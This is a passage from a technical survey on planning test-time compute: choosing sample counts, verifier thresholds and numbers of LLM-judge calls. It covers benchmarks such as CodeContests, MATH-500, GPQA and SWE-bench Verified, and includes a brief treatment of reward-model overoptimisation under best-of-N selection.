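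|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| Strongest model | 0.94 | 12.35 |
| Equal mixture of all models | 2.33 | 16.73 |
| Most accurate per unit cost | 3.74 | 19.81 |

The CodeContests regrets look small partly because these models solve few of the tasks. At budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256, SPLIT's plans solved 2.9%, 7.1%, 11.0% and 15.3% of the held-out tasks. The best configurations in hindsight averaged 9.7% over the four budgets, so SPLIT's regret of 0.62 points is about 6% of the achievable average. Choosing the most accurate model per unit cost lost more than a third of that average.

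SPLIT's advantage over the strongest model on CodeContests was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from 0.92 points better to 0.23 worse, so it may be due to chance. The result also depends on prices. When Iyengar set the same price per token for all models, or let it rise only with the square root of model size, always using the strongest model was optimal and SPLIT was about half a point behind. SPLIT's regret stayed between 0.45 and 0.62 under all five price schemes.

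On MATH, the 12.35-point gap comes mainly from small budgets. A budget of 4 is too small for even one sample from the 70B model, so the "strongest model" rule submits nothing, while SPLIT draws three samples from the 8B model and solves 36% of the problems. Choosing the strongest model that fits the budget would avoid much of this loss. With the same simulated verifier on CodeContests, SPLIT's regret was 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the strongest model.

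The comparison with independent errors is a fairer test of SPLIT's statistics because it changes only the assumptions. Assuming that the generators' failures are independent of each other, and that repeated verifier calls on one answer are too, more than doubled the regret on CodeContests and tripled it on MATH. Both differences were statistically significant.

CodeContests is a weak test of planning with an uncertain FPR. Its public tests rarely accept wrong programs, and the measured FPR is zero on most tasks and high on a few. Most of the tasks are not solved by any generator, so the main question is which model to use on the rest.

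Errors in the full test set also affect the measured regret. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, reports that additional generated tests and filtering reduced the dataset's estimated false-positive rate from 62% to 4%. However, *CodeContests+* (2025) reports many incorrect test cases in the dataset. A correct program that passes the public tests but fails one of these is wrongly counted as a false positive.

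### Why rough estimates can be enough

The planner needs to rank configurations correctly, but it doesn't need to predict their success rates exactly. Suppose two configurations would solve 12% and 10% of tasks, and SPLIT predicts 18% and 15%. The predictions are 6 and 5 points too high, but SPLIT still chooses the better configuration. If it predicted 13% and 14%, the errors would be only 1 and 4 points, but it would choose the worse configuration and solve 10% of tasks instead of 12%.

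In general, if e is the prediction minus the true success rate, then

regret ≤ e(chosen configuration) − e(best configuration)

The chosen configuration is the one with the highest predicted success. It can differ from the truly best configuration only if its prediction error (predicted minus true success) is higher than the best one's by at least the difference in their true success. An error that is the same for every configuration doesn't affect the choice.

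On CodeContests, the largest error among the 13 configurations averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget. The difference on the right of the inequality averaged 0.6 to 2.8 points, and regret averaged 0.2 to 1.2. On MATH, the largest error averaged 11.1 points, but regret averaged only 0.54.

Most of the shared error came from the choice of tasks. With only 70 CodeContests tasks in each half, one half could easily be harder than the other, and a configuration's true success rate differed by up to 3 to 8 points between them. A pilot with unusually easy tasks makes every configuration look better, which has little effect on their ranking. Small task sets also inflate the measured regret, because part of the lead of the best configuration in hindsight may be luck.

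Iyengar also proves a general limit on regret. If the pilot and evaluation tasks are random draws from the same population, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ spread + 2·√(½·(1/T₁ + 1/T₂)·ln(2K/δ))

Here T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pilot and evaluation tasks, K is the number of configurations, and the spread is the difference between SPLIT's highest and lowest errors on the pilot tasks. With 70 tasks in each half, 13 configurations and a δ of 0.05, the second term alone is 60 percentage points, so the guarantee is useless at this scale. Reducing that term to 5 points would take about 10,000 tasks in each half. Doubling the number of configurations to 26 would raise the term only from 60 to 63 points.

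### Forecasts far beyond the pilot

Some decisions do need an accurate estimate of the success rate, such as whether a larger budget helps enough to justify the extra samples. Iyengar therefore used 32 samples per task to forecast success at up to 8,192 samples on the same tasks, and compared SPLIT with a power law fitted to the pilot's success rates.

With the simulated verifier, SPLIT's error averaged 1.9 points over MATH and CodeContests, and the power law's averaged 7.6. The power law kept predicting growth after false positives had stopped it, while SPLIT's formula includes the ceiling they impose. With the real public tests on CodeContests, the average errors over several pilot sizes were 2.1 points for SPLIT and 2.8 for the power law. The gap is smaller because those tests accept few wrong programs, so leaving out the ceiling adds less error.

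For coverage, which has no verifier errors, the power law was slightly better, with an error of 2.6 points against 3.3. This seems to conflict with Kazdan and colleagues, who drew on the same MATH and CodeContests samples and found that their beta-binomial fit predicted coverage far better than a power law. Much of the disagreement is probably because the two comparisons used different power-law curves. Kazdan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of coverage against the logarithm of n, which can predict coverage above 100%. Iyengar used Brown and colleagues' curve, in which the logarithm of coverage is a power of n, so coverage can level off at 100%.

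All these forecasts require a pilot drawn from the generators the team will use. When Iyengar built small pilots from the oldest of the 175 software agents, every method badly underestimated the coverage of the later, stronger agents.

### Adding a cost for wrong answers

SPLIT counts a wrong answer and an abstention as the same failure, so the sample count depends on the budget and not on the harm from false positives. The planner can choose which samples to draw, but it gives no basis for stopping before the budget runs out.

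The formula would account for the cost of wrong answers if a_m were replaced with a_m − c·(s_m − a_m). It would then give the expected payoff at cost ratio c, because the probability of submitting a wrong answer has the same form as the probability of success, with s_m − a_m in place of a_m. In the earlier example with models A and B, adding one sample from B to one from A raises the success rate from 27% to 32%. At a cost ratio of 1, however, the extra sample lowers the expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.18, because B's accepted answers are correct at most half the time and are sometimes submitted instead of A's.

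The search would also have to include smaller values of n, down to zero. Iyengar has not tested this version, and its regret could be higher. Two plans that each use the whole budget often share the same errors, which cancel when the plans are compared. A plan with 2 samples and a plan with 200 share fewer errors, because an error in the FPR on hard tasks affects the second plan far more. Abstaining always has a payoff of zero, so no errors cancel when a plan is compared with it.

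The size of the pilot is another reason for caution. Each CodeContests split had 6,720 labelled programs (three generators, 70 tasks and 32 samples per task). Running tests produced those labels with little effort, but a team that needs experts to label its answers may have only a hundred or so, as in the worked example, and the regrets in the table don't apply to pilots that small.

Duplicates and near-duplicates, which SPLIT doesn't model, further reduce the information in a pilot. If the samples are independent draws and the tests are fixed, the formula still holds for a task's true rates. But 28 wrong programs may contain only three distinct mistakes, and the FPR on that task is then much less certain than it would be with 28 different ones.

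The generators in these experiments date from 2024, so the best sample counts and mixtures probably won't hold for current models.

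## LLM judges on MATH-500 and GPQA: more samples or more checks

Running a program against its tests takes very little compute, but one call to an LLM judge can take as much as drawing another answer. If the two take the same amount, drawing n answers and judging each one k times uses the compute of n(1 + k) calls. A budget of 40 calls then allows 20 answers with one judgment each, or 4 answers each decided by a majority vote of nine judgments. Judging each answer nine times is worthwhile only if the extra judgments correct the judge's mistakes instead of repeating them.

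### When a majority vote lowers the ceiling

Iyengar gives each answer an acceptance propensity, q, the probability that a single judge call accepts it. Given q, the calls on one answer are independent, but q varies across answers. A persuasive wrong answer might have a q of 0.75 and a crude one a q of 0.05. With nine calls, the majority accepts the persuasive answer 95% of the time and the crude one almost never. As the number of calls, k, grows, the vote becomes nearly certain to accept answers with q above one half and reject those with q below it. More calls therefore make the verdict on an answer more consistent, even when it is wrong.

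Let T_k and F_k be the true-positive and false-positive rates of a majority of k calls. On a task with solve rate p, the precision ceiling is

p·T_k/(p·T_k + (1 − p)·F_k)

Dividing the top and bottom by p·T_k shows that the number of calls matters only through the ratio F_k/T_k. A majority of k calls therefore gives a lower ceiling than a single call exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

In words, the vote does harm if it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

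In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers have a q of 0.75 and 40% have a q of 0.05. Judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the other 10%. The solve rate is 0.4.

| Judge calls per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 90% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 90% | 54.1% |
| 9 | 57.1% | 90% | 51.3% |
| no limit | 60.0% | 90% | 50.0% |

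At a cost ratio of 1, the break-even precision is 50%, so enough voting would eliminate the expected payoff. Someone who knew only the single-call rates of 47% and 90% and assumed independent calls would expect nine calls to raise the ceiling to 61%.

The ceiling can rise even when the false-positive rate (FPR) rises. If every correct answer has a q of 0.6, unlimited voting raises the acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67. It raises the acceptance of wrong answers from 47% to 60%, a factor of only 1.28, so the ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6%.

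The same comparison of ratios works for any voting rule. Suppose the system accepts an answer only if all three calls accept it. In the example from the table, this cuts the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 25% and leaves the rate for correct answers at 90%, so the ceiling rises to 70%. In the case where every correct answer has a q of 0.6, the same rule cuts the acceptance rate for correct answers to 22%, and the ceiling falls to 36%. Which rule is better depends on the propensities, which can't be determined from single-call error rates.

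### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released. Eight LLM judges assessed 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The questions were the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 646 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Iyengar treated each call as going to one of the eight judges at random, so an answer's propensity is the share of the eight that accepted it.

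| Change from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 0.507 to 0.534 (× 1.05) | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 0.931 to 0.955 (× 1.03) | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling, task by task | lower on 61% of tasks | higher on 86% of tasks |
| Average ceiling | about 0.72 in both cases | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in success rate | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points at n = 4, 16 and 64 |

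MATH-500 only just meets the condition for harm, and the effect on success is negligible. The eight extra calls per answer don't help, because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, and voting removed a quarter of the false acceptances.

The MATH-500 figures also bear on the sample count. About 78% of the answers are correct, so with one judge call per answer, a single attempt submits a correct answer on 73% of tasks and a wrong one on 11%. Success with several samples was about 81%. If the system then almost never abstains, it submits a wrong answer on about 19% of tasks. When a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains (a cost ratio of 1), the expected payoff is 0.61 with one attempt and 0.62 with several. At a cost ratio of 4, it falls from 0.28 to 0.05. With judges that accept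 half of all wrong answers, drawing more samples therefore helps little at the lower ratio and clearly hurts at the higher one.

These results come from a panel of different judges. Calling a single judge nine times would probably help less, since repeated calls to the same model are likely to share more mistakes than calls to different models.

A panel of LLM judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because the judges' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, where the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct label. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for several answers to one pilot task, nine such judges carry about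 as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/φ, or 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong label. The panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member on one dataset, but 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on the other two.

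Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, so the correlation might differ in mathematics. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when judges chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 for its main panel of ten judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 among its high-accuracy frontier judges, even though they came from different providers. The best panels mixed frontier models with open-weight ones.

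Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy, but this recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weighted ensembles could pick correct answers up to 11.2 points more often than a plain average. These results are compatible because Kohli's judges had similar error rates on the main dataset, between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from favouring some over others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' verifiers differed in success rate by up to 37.5 points. Weighting can reduce the influence of the bad verifiers, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the good ones share.

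### Pooled error rates overstate the gain

Iyengar found that applying one set of judge error rates, estimated from the pilot's pooled answers, to every GPQA task predicts roughly two to three times the real gain from nine calls.

| Gain from nine calls instead of one, in points | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Predicted from pooled judge rates | 3.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
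| Predicted from the pilot's own tasks | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The pooled prediction is wrong because judge accuracy varies with task difficulty. On GPQA, the judges' per-task true-positive rate (TPR) and FPR had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 with what Iyengar calls task difficulty. Elsewhere the paper uses that term for the solve rate, so the judges seem more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers on easy tasks.

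An invented example shows how this inflates the forecast. Half the tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.8, and judges are lenient on them, with a q of 0.95 for correct answers and 0.7 for wrong ones. The other half are hard, with a solve rate of 0.2. The judges are strict on these but can barely tell right from wrong, with a q of 0.4 for correct answers and 0.35 for wrong ones.

| | Ceiling with one call | Ceiling with nine calls |
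|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 84.4% | 81.6% |
| Hard tasks | 22.2% | 28.0% |
| Average of the two | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Average predicted from pooled rates | 61.1% | 65.8% |

Pooling predicts a gain of 4.7 points, but the true gain is 1.5. Four fifths of wrong answers come from hard tasks, where most judge calls reject them. The pooled estimate therefore implies that voting removes wrong answers on all tasks, although on easy tasks voting accepts more of them. Four fifths of correct answers come from easy tasks, so the pooled rate at which judges recognise correct answers is far too high for hard questions.

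The pooled rates also make the overall success rate look too high. In this example, at a cost ratio of 1.3, unlimited sampling with one call per answer would appear to gain 0.11 per task but would actually lose 0.07.

Iyengar's remedy is to keep each pilot task's answers together:

1. For each labelled answer, record the share of judges that accepted it, and use that share as q.
2. Calculate the probability that a majority of k calls would accept the answer.
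3. Within each task, average these probabilities to get the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted (a) and the chance that it is accepted at all (s).
4. Put a and s into the success formula for one task and average the results over tasks.

With 32 samples per task, this predicted the GPQA gain to within 0.2 points at every n. Using each task's true rates fixed the pooled forecast, but a more flexible distribution of solve rates did not. The link between judge accuracy and task difficulty therefore probably caused the forecast's error. A statistical model with separate terms for each judge, answer and task did little better than pooling, predicting gains of 3.4, 6.6 and 9.6 points.

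The remedy needs a large pilot. Using half of the GPQA questions, with 32 answers each, requires 10,336 labelled answers with eight verdicts per answer. These labels are easy to get for multiple-choice questions with an answer key, but not for work that experts must label. Also, if none of a task's 32 pilot samples is correct, the forecast for that task is zero at any n, so predictions far beyond the tested range of 64 samples could be too low.

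### Dividing the budget

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, looked for a general rule for splitting compute. Their verifier is a language model that writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. The system draws S solutions, checks each one V times, and submits the solution with the highest average score. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is proportional to

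S(1 + λV)

One study drew up to 128 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked each solution up to 128 times. It found the best number of solutions, S, and checks per solution, V, for every budget C. In the fitted power laws, the best S grew as C^0.57 and the best V as C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, a system should therefore draw about 4.9 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.9 times as often.

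The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. The number of solutions grew faster in all three cases, but the split depends on the model. The fits also hold only locally. Once V is large, the cost is almost proportional to S times V, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. For the 70B model they add up to 1.12, so a system that followed them far enough would exceed its budget.

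Iyengar adapted the rule to the eight-judge data by starting with one call per answer at the smallest budget, 16 units. The number of answers then grows as the budget to the power 0.57, and the number of calls per answer as the budget to the power 0.39, reaching about five calls per answer at the largest budget, 1,024 units. The table shows regret in percentage points, averaged over the whole range of budgets, when each judge call uses as much of the budget as one answer.

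| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from the pilot's own tasks | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Plan from pooled rates, with correlated calls | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Plan assuming independent calls | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Rule of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The rule does well on MATH-500, but so does any method that makes few calls. On GPQA it loses 1.2 points, probably because it adds calls too slowly for judges whose mistakes a vote can correct. Always making nine calls is worse still, although nine calls beat one at every n that Iyengar reports. With nine calls, each answer uses 10 units, so a budget of 16 covers only one answer. A real system could make fewer calls by ending a vote once five agree.

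Iyengar notes that the adaptation is rough. Singhi and colleagues averaged scores to rank solutions, while Iyengar's system accepts or rejects them, so the GPQA result shows that the rule may not transfer to another verifier but does not refute the original finding. The pooled plan overstated the benefit of nine calls by a factor of two or more, yet its regret was only 0.11 points, because choosing a good plan depends more on ranking the options correctly than on forecasting accurately. This result applies to a fixed budget with no penalty for wrong answers.

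Singhi and colleagues also asked whether a system should use compute on checks. They compared their verifier with majority voting over final answers, which uses all the compute to generate solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the verifier needed 8 times the compute to match majority voting's best result, and 128 times to beat it by 3.8%. On GPQA, Llama-3.3-70B needed 256 times the compute for a 2.5% gain, which is fewer than two of the 64 questions used.

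A version of the 8B model trained on GPT-4o's checks matched the untrained version's accuracy with up to 16 times less compute. The verifier helped most on hard problems, with relative improvements of up to 30% over majority voting. Majority voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it can't replace a verifier for proofs or most code.

### Choosing a judge by verifier gain

A better judge can do more than repeated calls to a poor one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared judges by their verifier gain, the precision of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. In the notation used here,

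gain = precision − p = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/s

The running example has a gain of 49.4 points (79.4 − 30). A judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a gain of zero, even if its verdicts look accurate on a set of mostly correct answers.

The study covered 37 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Each judge reasoned about an answer and then marked it correct or incorrect. To test verifier gain, Lu and colleagues resampled answers with all 144 pairings of 12 solvers and 12 judges. The solver tried each problem until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times, and the system kept the last answer if the judge accepted none. Verifier gain predicted which pairings improved most, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

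Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging answers from other models in their family, and most from judging those from other families. The more similar the solver's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from judging themselves because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

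Part of the difference may come from the measure. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from any judge. When a strong model judges itself, the solver is always strong too, while the model's average over other families includes weak solvers with much more room to improve. The higher FPR in self-judging suggests a real bias, but strong solvers' mistakes are also harder for any judge to catch. A cleaner test would have several judges assess the same solver's answers.

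Verifier gain also has the pooling problem. Lu and colleagues treat precision over a whole dataset as the limit of resampling, which is correct only if all tasks are alike. In the earlier mixture of solvable and hopeless tasks, the pooled gain is 50 points, but the real gain from unlimited sampling is 19. The resampling test would not have revealed this error, because a correlation can be high even when every predicted gain is too large. For a single attempt with a fixed generator, ranking judges by verifier gain gives the same order as ranking them by precision. But a team that plans to resample should calculate each judge's ceiling task by task and compare the averages.

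## Reward models and patch verifiers: sample count under top-score selection

A system can turn a reward model's scores into verdicts by accepting every answer that scores at or above a threshold. The earlier formulas then apply, but the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) depend on the threshold, and raising it can only lower them. Top-score selection has no threshold, so it has no fixed FPR. It selects a wrong answer if that answer outscores all the other candidates, and the score needed to do so tends to rise with n.

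### Thresholds for different generators

On HumanEval, wrong programs from stronger models passed the unit tests more often. Iyengar looked for the same effect in 19 reward models that scored answers to MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance.

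The larger model's answers generally score higher, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the scores of a smaller model's correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with means of 6 and 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 4.72 accepts 90% of the correct answers and 24% of the wrong ones. If every answer from a larger model scores half a point more, the same threshold accepts 41% of its wrong answers. Raising the threshold by half a point returns the FPR to 24% and the TPR to 90%.

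Resetting a threshold in this way requires only correct answers from the new generator, though measuring the new FPR still requires wrong ones. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust. With top-score selection, a uniform shift in scores has no effect if all candidates come from one generator, because it preserves their ranking. If a system ranks answers from two generators together, the shift favours the generator with the higher scores.

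### The success formula for the highest score

Let Y be the score of a correct answer, and let H(y) be the probability that a random sample, right or wrong, scores below y. Any given candidate is correct with probability p. It then wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability H(Y)^(n−1). Averaging over Y and adding up the n candidates gives Iyengar's formula:

probability of success = n·p·E[H(Y)^(n−1)]

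The formula assumes independent candidates and no ties. If scores fall into bins and the system breaks ties at random, the selected candidate is in bin b with probability R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n, where R_b is the share of samples in bin b or below. That candidate is correct with probability equal to the bin's precision. The success probability is the sum, over all bins, of the product of these two probabilities.

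As n grows, the highest score moves towards the top of the range, so the success rate approaches the precision of the highest bin. With a fixed threshold, it approaches the average precision of everything above the threshold, which can be very different.

Consider an invented verifier on a task with a solve rate of 0.3. For every 1,000 samples, its scores fall into three bins:

| Bin | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
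|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Middle | 198 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Low | 100 | 650 | 13.3% |

The verifier is useful over most of its range but gives its highest scores mainly to wrong answers, perhaps because a certain style of writing misleads it. The success probability under top-score selection is

0.2 + 0.625·0.99^n − 0.692·0.75^n

The next table compares this with first-accepted selection at a threshold that accepts the top and middle bins.

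| n | Highest score | First accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 61.0% |
| 12 | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| 50 | 57.8% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| no limit | 20.0% | 80.0% |

Top-score selection does best at n = 12, but as n grows, it eventually does worse than a single sample. Extra samples at first mostly replace a low-bin candidate with a middle-bin one, and later mostly replace a middle-bin candidate with a top-bin one. The threshold avoids the decline because it treats the top and middle bins alike, but it does worse at small n because it sometimes submits nothing.

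### What the ROC curve determines

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The acceptance rate at threshold y is TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p), and H(y) is one minus that rate. The ROC curve and the solve rate therefore determine the success probability at every n. Dorner et al. use this relationship in *ROC-N-Reroll* to analyse both top-score selection and sampling until the verifier accepts.

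The limit depends only on the slope of the curve at its bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so high that almost nothing passes. In the example, the top bin contains 0.67% of correct answers and 1.14% of wrong ones, so the slope there is 0.58. Multiplying the task's odds of 3 to 7 by this slope gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

A common summary of a verifier is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It determines the success probability at n = 2, which is

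p² + 2p(1 − p)·AUC

The example has an AUC of 0.79, which gives the 42.4% in the table. But the top bin contains only 1% of the answers, so it barely affects the AUC, even though it alone determines the limit. This helps explain why results at small n do not generally predict those at large n, as Dorner et al. proved.

In the example, sampling until acceptance succeeds more often than top-score selection for the same average compute. The threshold accepts a quarter of all samples, so a system with no sample limit draws four on average, and it succeeds 80% of the time. Top-score selection from exactly four samples succeeds 58% of the time. The system with no limit keeps drawing past four if it hasn't accepted a sample yet, whereas top-score selection always stops there.

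Dorner et al. also find that the methods approach the same accuracy as compute grows if the threshold rises with the budget until only the very highest scores pass. In the example, both would approach 20% accuracy, so a larger budget alone is no reason to raise the threshold.

### Labelling the top of the score range

A pilot of randomly chosen answers contains few with very high scores. In the example, 100 labelled answers have a 37% chance of containing none from the top bin. Someone whose pilot contained none would expect accuracy to level off at about 82%, when it actually falls to 20%.

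In general, success at sample count n depends mostly on the answers with roughly the top 1/n of scores. A team needs to score about 1,000 answers to find ten in the top 1%, but it only has to label those ten. If it scored 5,000 answers, labelled the 50 highest and found 10 correct, the 95% interval for precision in the top 1% would be 10% to 34%, which is enough to rule out n = 100 in favour of n = 12.

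The 5,000 answers should come from many tasks, and the team should check whether the top 50 come from only a few of them. Reward models often give higher scores to all answers on easy tasks. The 50 highest-scoring answers may come from those tasks and make the verifier look reliable on high-scoring answers, even if it ranks answers badly within each hard task. Taking the highest-scoring answer from each of 50 tasks avoids this.

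### The cost of wrong answers

With a cost ratio of c, top-score selection has an expected payoff of

P − c·(1 − P) = (1 + c)·P − c

where P is the success probability. The system always submits something, so every failure is a wrong answer. The n with the highest accuracy therefore also has the highest payoff, whatever the cost ratio. This differs from the HumanEval results, where a higher cost ratio lowered the best n because first-accepted selection could abstain.

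The cost ratio c still determines whether to use the system at all. The break-even value of P is again c/(1 + c), which is 75% when c = 3. In the example, P never exceeds 73.2%, so the system should not answer.

A minimum score lets the system abstain when even its best candidate scores poorly. Suppose it submits the highest-scoring answer only if that answer is in the middle or top bin. At a cost ratio of 3, the expected payoff then peaks at +0.11, when n = 4. If wrong answers carry no extra penalty, the best n with the same minimum score is 13. The minimum score therefore makes it worth using a system that would otherwise lose on average, but it also makes the best n depend on the cost ratio again.

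### When accuracy turns down

The best-known early study of this decline is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models to imitate a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. As they selected more strongly for the proxy's score, the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

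Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study when this happens with answers that are either right or wrong. With many samples, the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Each of these top scores depends on the upper tail (the rare high values) of its score distribution.

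In the normal case, correct answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have scores with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Drawing a second sample raises the chance of selecting a correct answer if μ_c is above μ_w. At very large n, the top-scoring answer almost always comes from the distribution with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means, because its maximum grows faster.

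| | Wrong answers vary less | Wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | rises towards 100% | rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | falls, then rises towards 100% | falls towards 0% |

When accuracy rises and then falls, the two maxima are about equal at

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This is a rough scale for the turning point, not the exact best n, and it leaves out the solve rate. It matched the peaks well in simulations with normally distributed scores.

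Yano and colleagues scored up to 10,000 answers per problem from the samples that Brown and colleagues released, using six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in every combination of reward model and dataset they list. Wrong answers usually varied more, and both conditions for a later decline held in 71% of the problem-level cases. Putting some of their dataset-level means and variances into the formula gives very different turning points:

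| Reward model and answers | Gap between means | Standard deviations (correct, wrong) | n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | 1.2 | 0.70, 1.18 | 22 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3-8B on MATH | 2.7 | 1.92, 2.85 | 72 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B on MATH | 7 | 7.28, 8.60 | 1.2 million |

A turning point of 1.2 million samples has no practical importance. So even when the conditions for a decline hold, performance can improve steadily at every n a team could afford.

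The exponential also makes n* very sensitive to errors in the estimates, so the formula is more useful for recognising a risk than for setting n. In the first row, the standard deviations differ by 0.48, but a pilot estimate of 0.39 would give an n* of 114 instead of 22.

With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at n = 32 samples to 39.5% at n = 8,192. In the cases that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking, accuracy rose from 15.7% at n = 32 to a peak of 16.2% at n = 256, then fell to 4.9% at n = 8,192. A system that cannot tell these cases from the others should still choose a large n if compute is not a constraint, because accuracy over all problems keeps rising.

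The last figure, for n = 8,192, may depend on which 10,000 answers were generated. Most simulated draws of that size include the highest-scoring of the 10,000 answers, so accuracy on a problem depends largely on whether that one answer is correct. A fresh set of 10,000 might have a different top-scoring answer.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also doubtful. When one Skywork reward model scored Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, the scores of correct answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality on 45% of problems, and the scores of wrong answers passed on only 23%. The formula for n* depends on this assumption, though the general argument about tails does not. Yano and colleagues also use the formula to stop sampling early without labels.

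### Thresholds for software patches

Iyengar tested the joint choice of threshold and sample count on SWE-bench Verified. The candidate patches came from the public R2E-Gym release, in which a 32-billion-parameter agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues. The verifier was a language model that read each patch without running any code and estimated the probability that it was correct. For each sample count n from 1 to 16, the SPLIT planner chose among no threshold and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If several patches passed, the system picked one at random.

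With one attempt, the agent resolved 32.5% of issues. Applying a threshold of 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there were no others to submit. This implies that about 77% of the correct patches scored at least 0.5 (25.1/32.5). SPLIT selected no threshold at n = 1, a lenient one at n = 2 and a stricter one from n = 4. With more attempts, rejecting a correct patch matters less because another may pass, but accepting a wrong one matters as much as before.

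The choice at n = 1 assumes that a wrong patch is no worse than no patch. Without a threshold, 67.5% of issues get a wrong patch. The threshold of 0.5 lowers the share of issues that get a correct patch by 7.4 points. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is worth using when it rejects more than 7.4/67.5, or 11%, of the wrong patches. If a wrong patch does four times as much harm, the threshold needs to reject only 3%. Almost any useful verifier would do that, so a team that cares about wrong patches should probably filter even a single attempt.

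The table gives the average regret on issues that SPLIT had not used for planning.

| Method | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SPLIT, error rates that vary with the issue | 0.33 |
| SPLIT, automatic choice between verifier models | 0.56 |
| SPLIT, simpler verifier model | 2.36 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No verifier | 3.58 |

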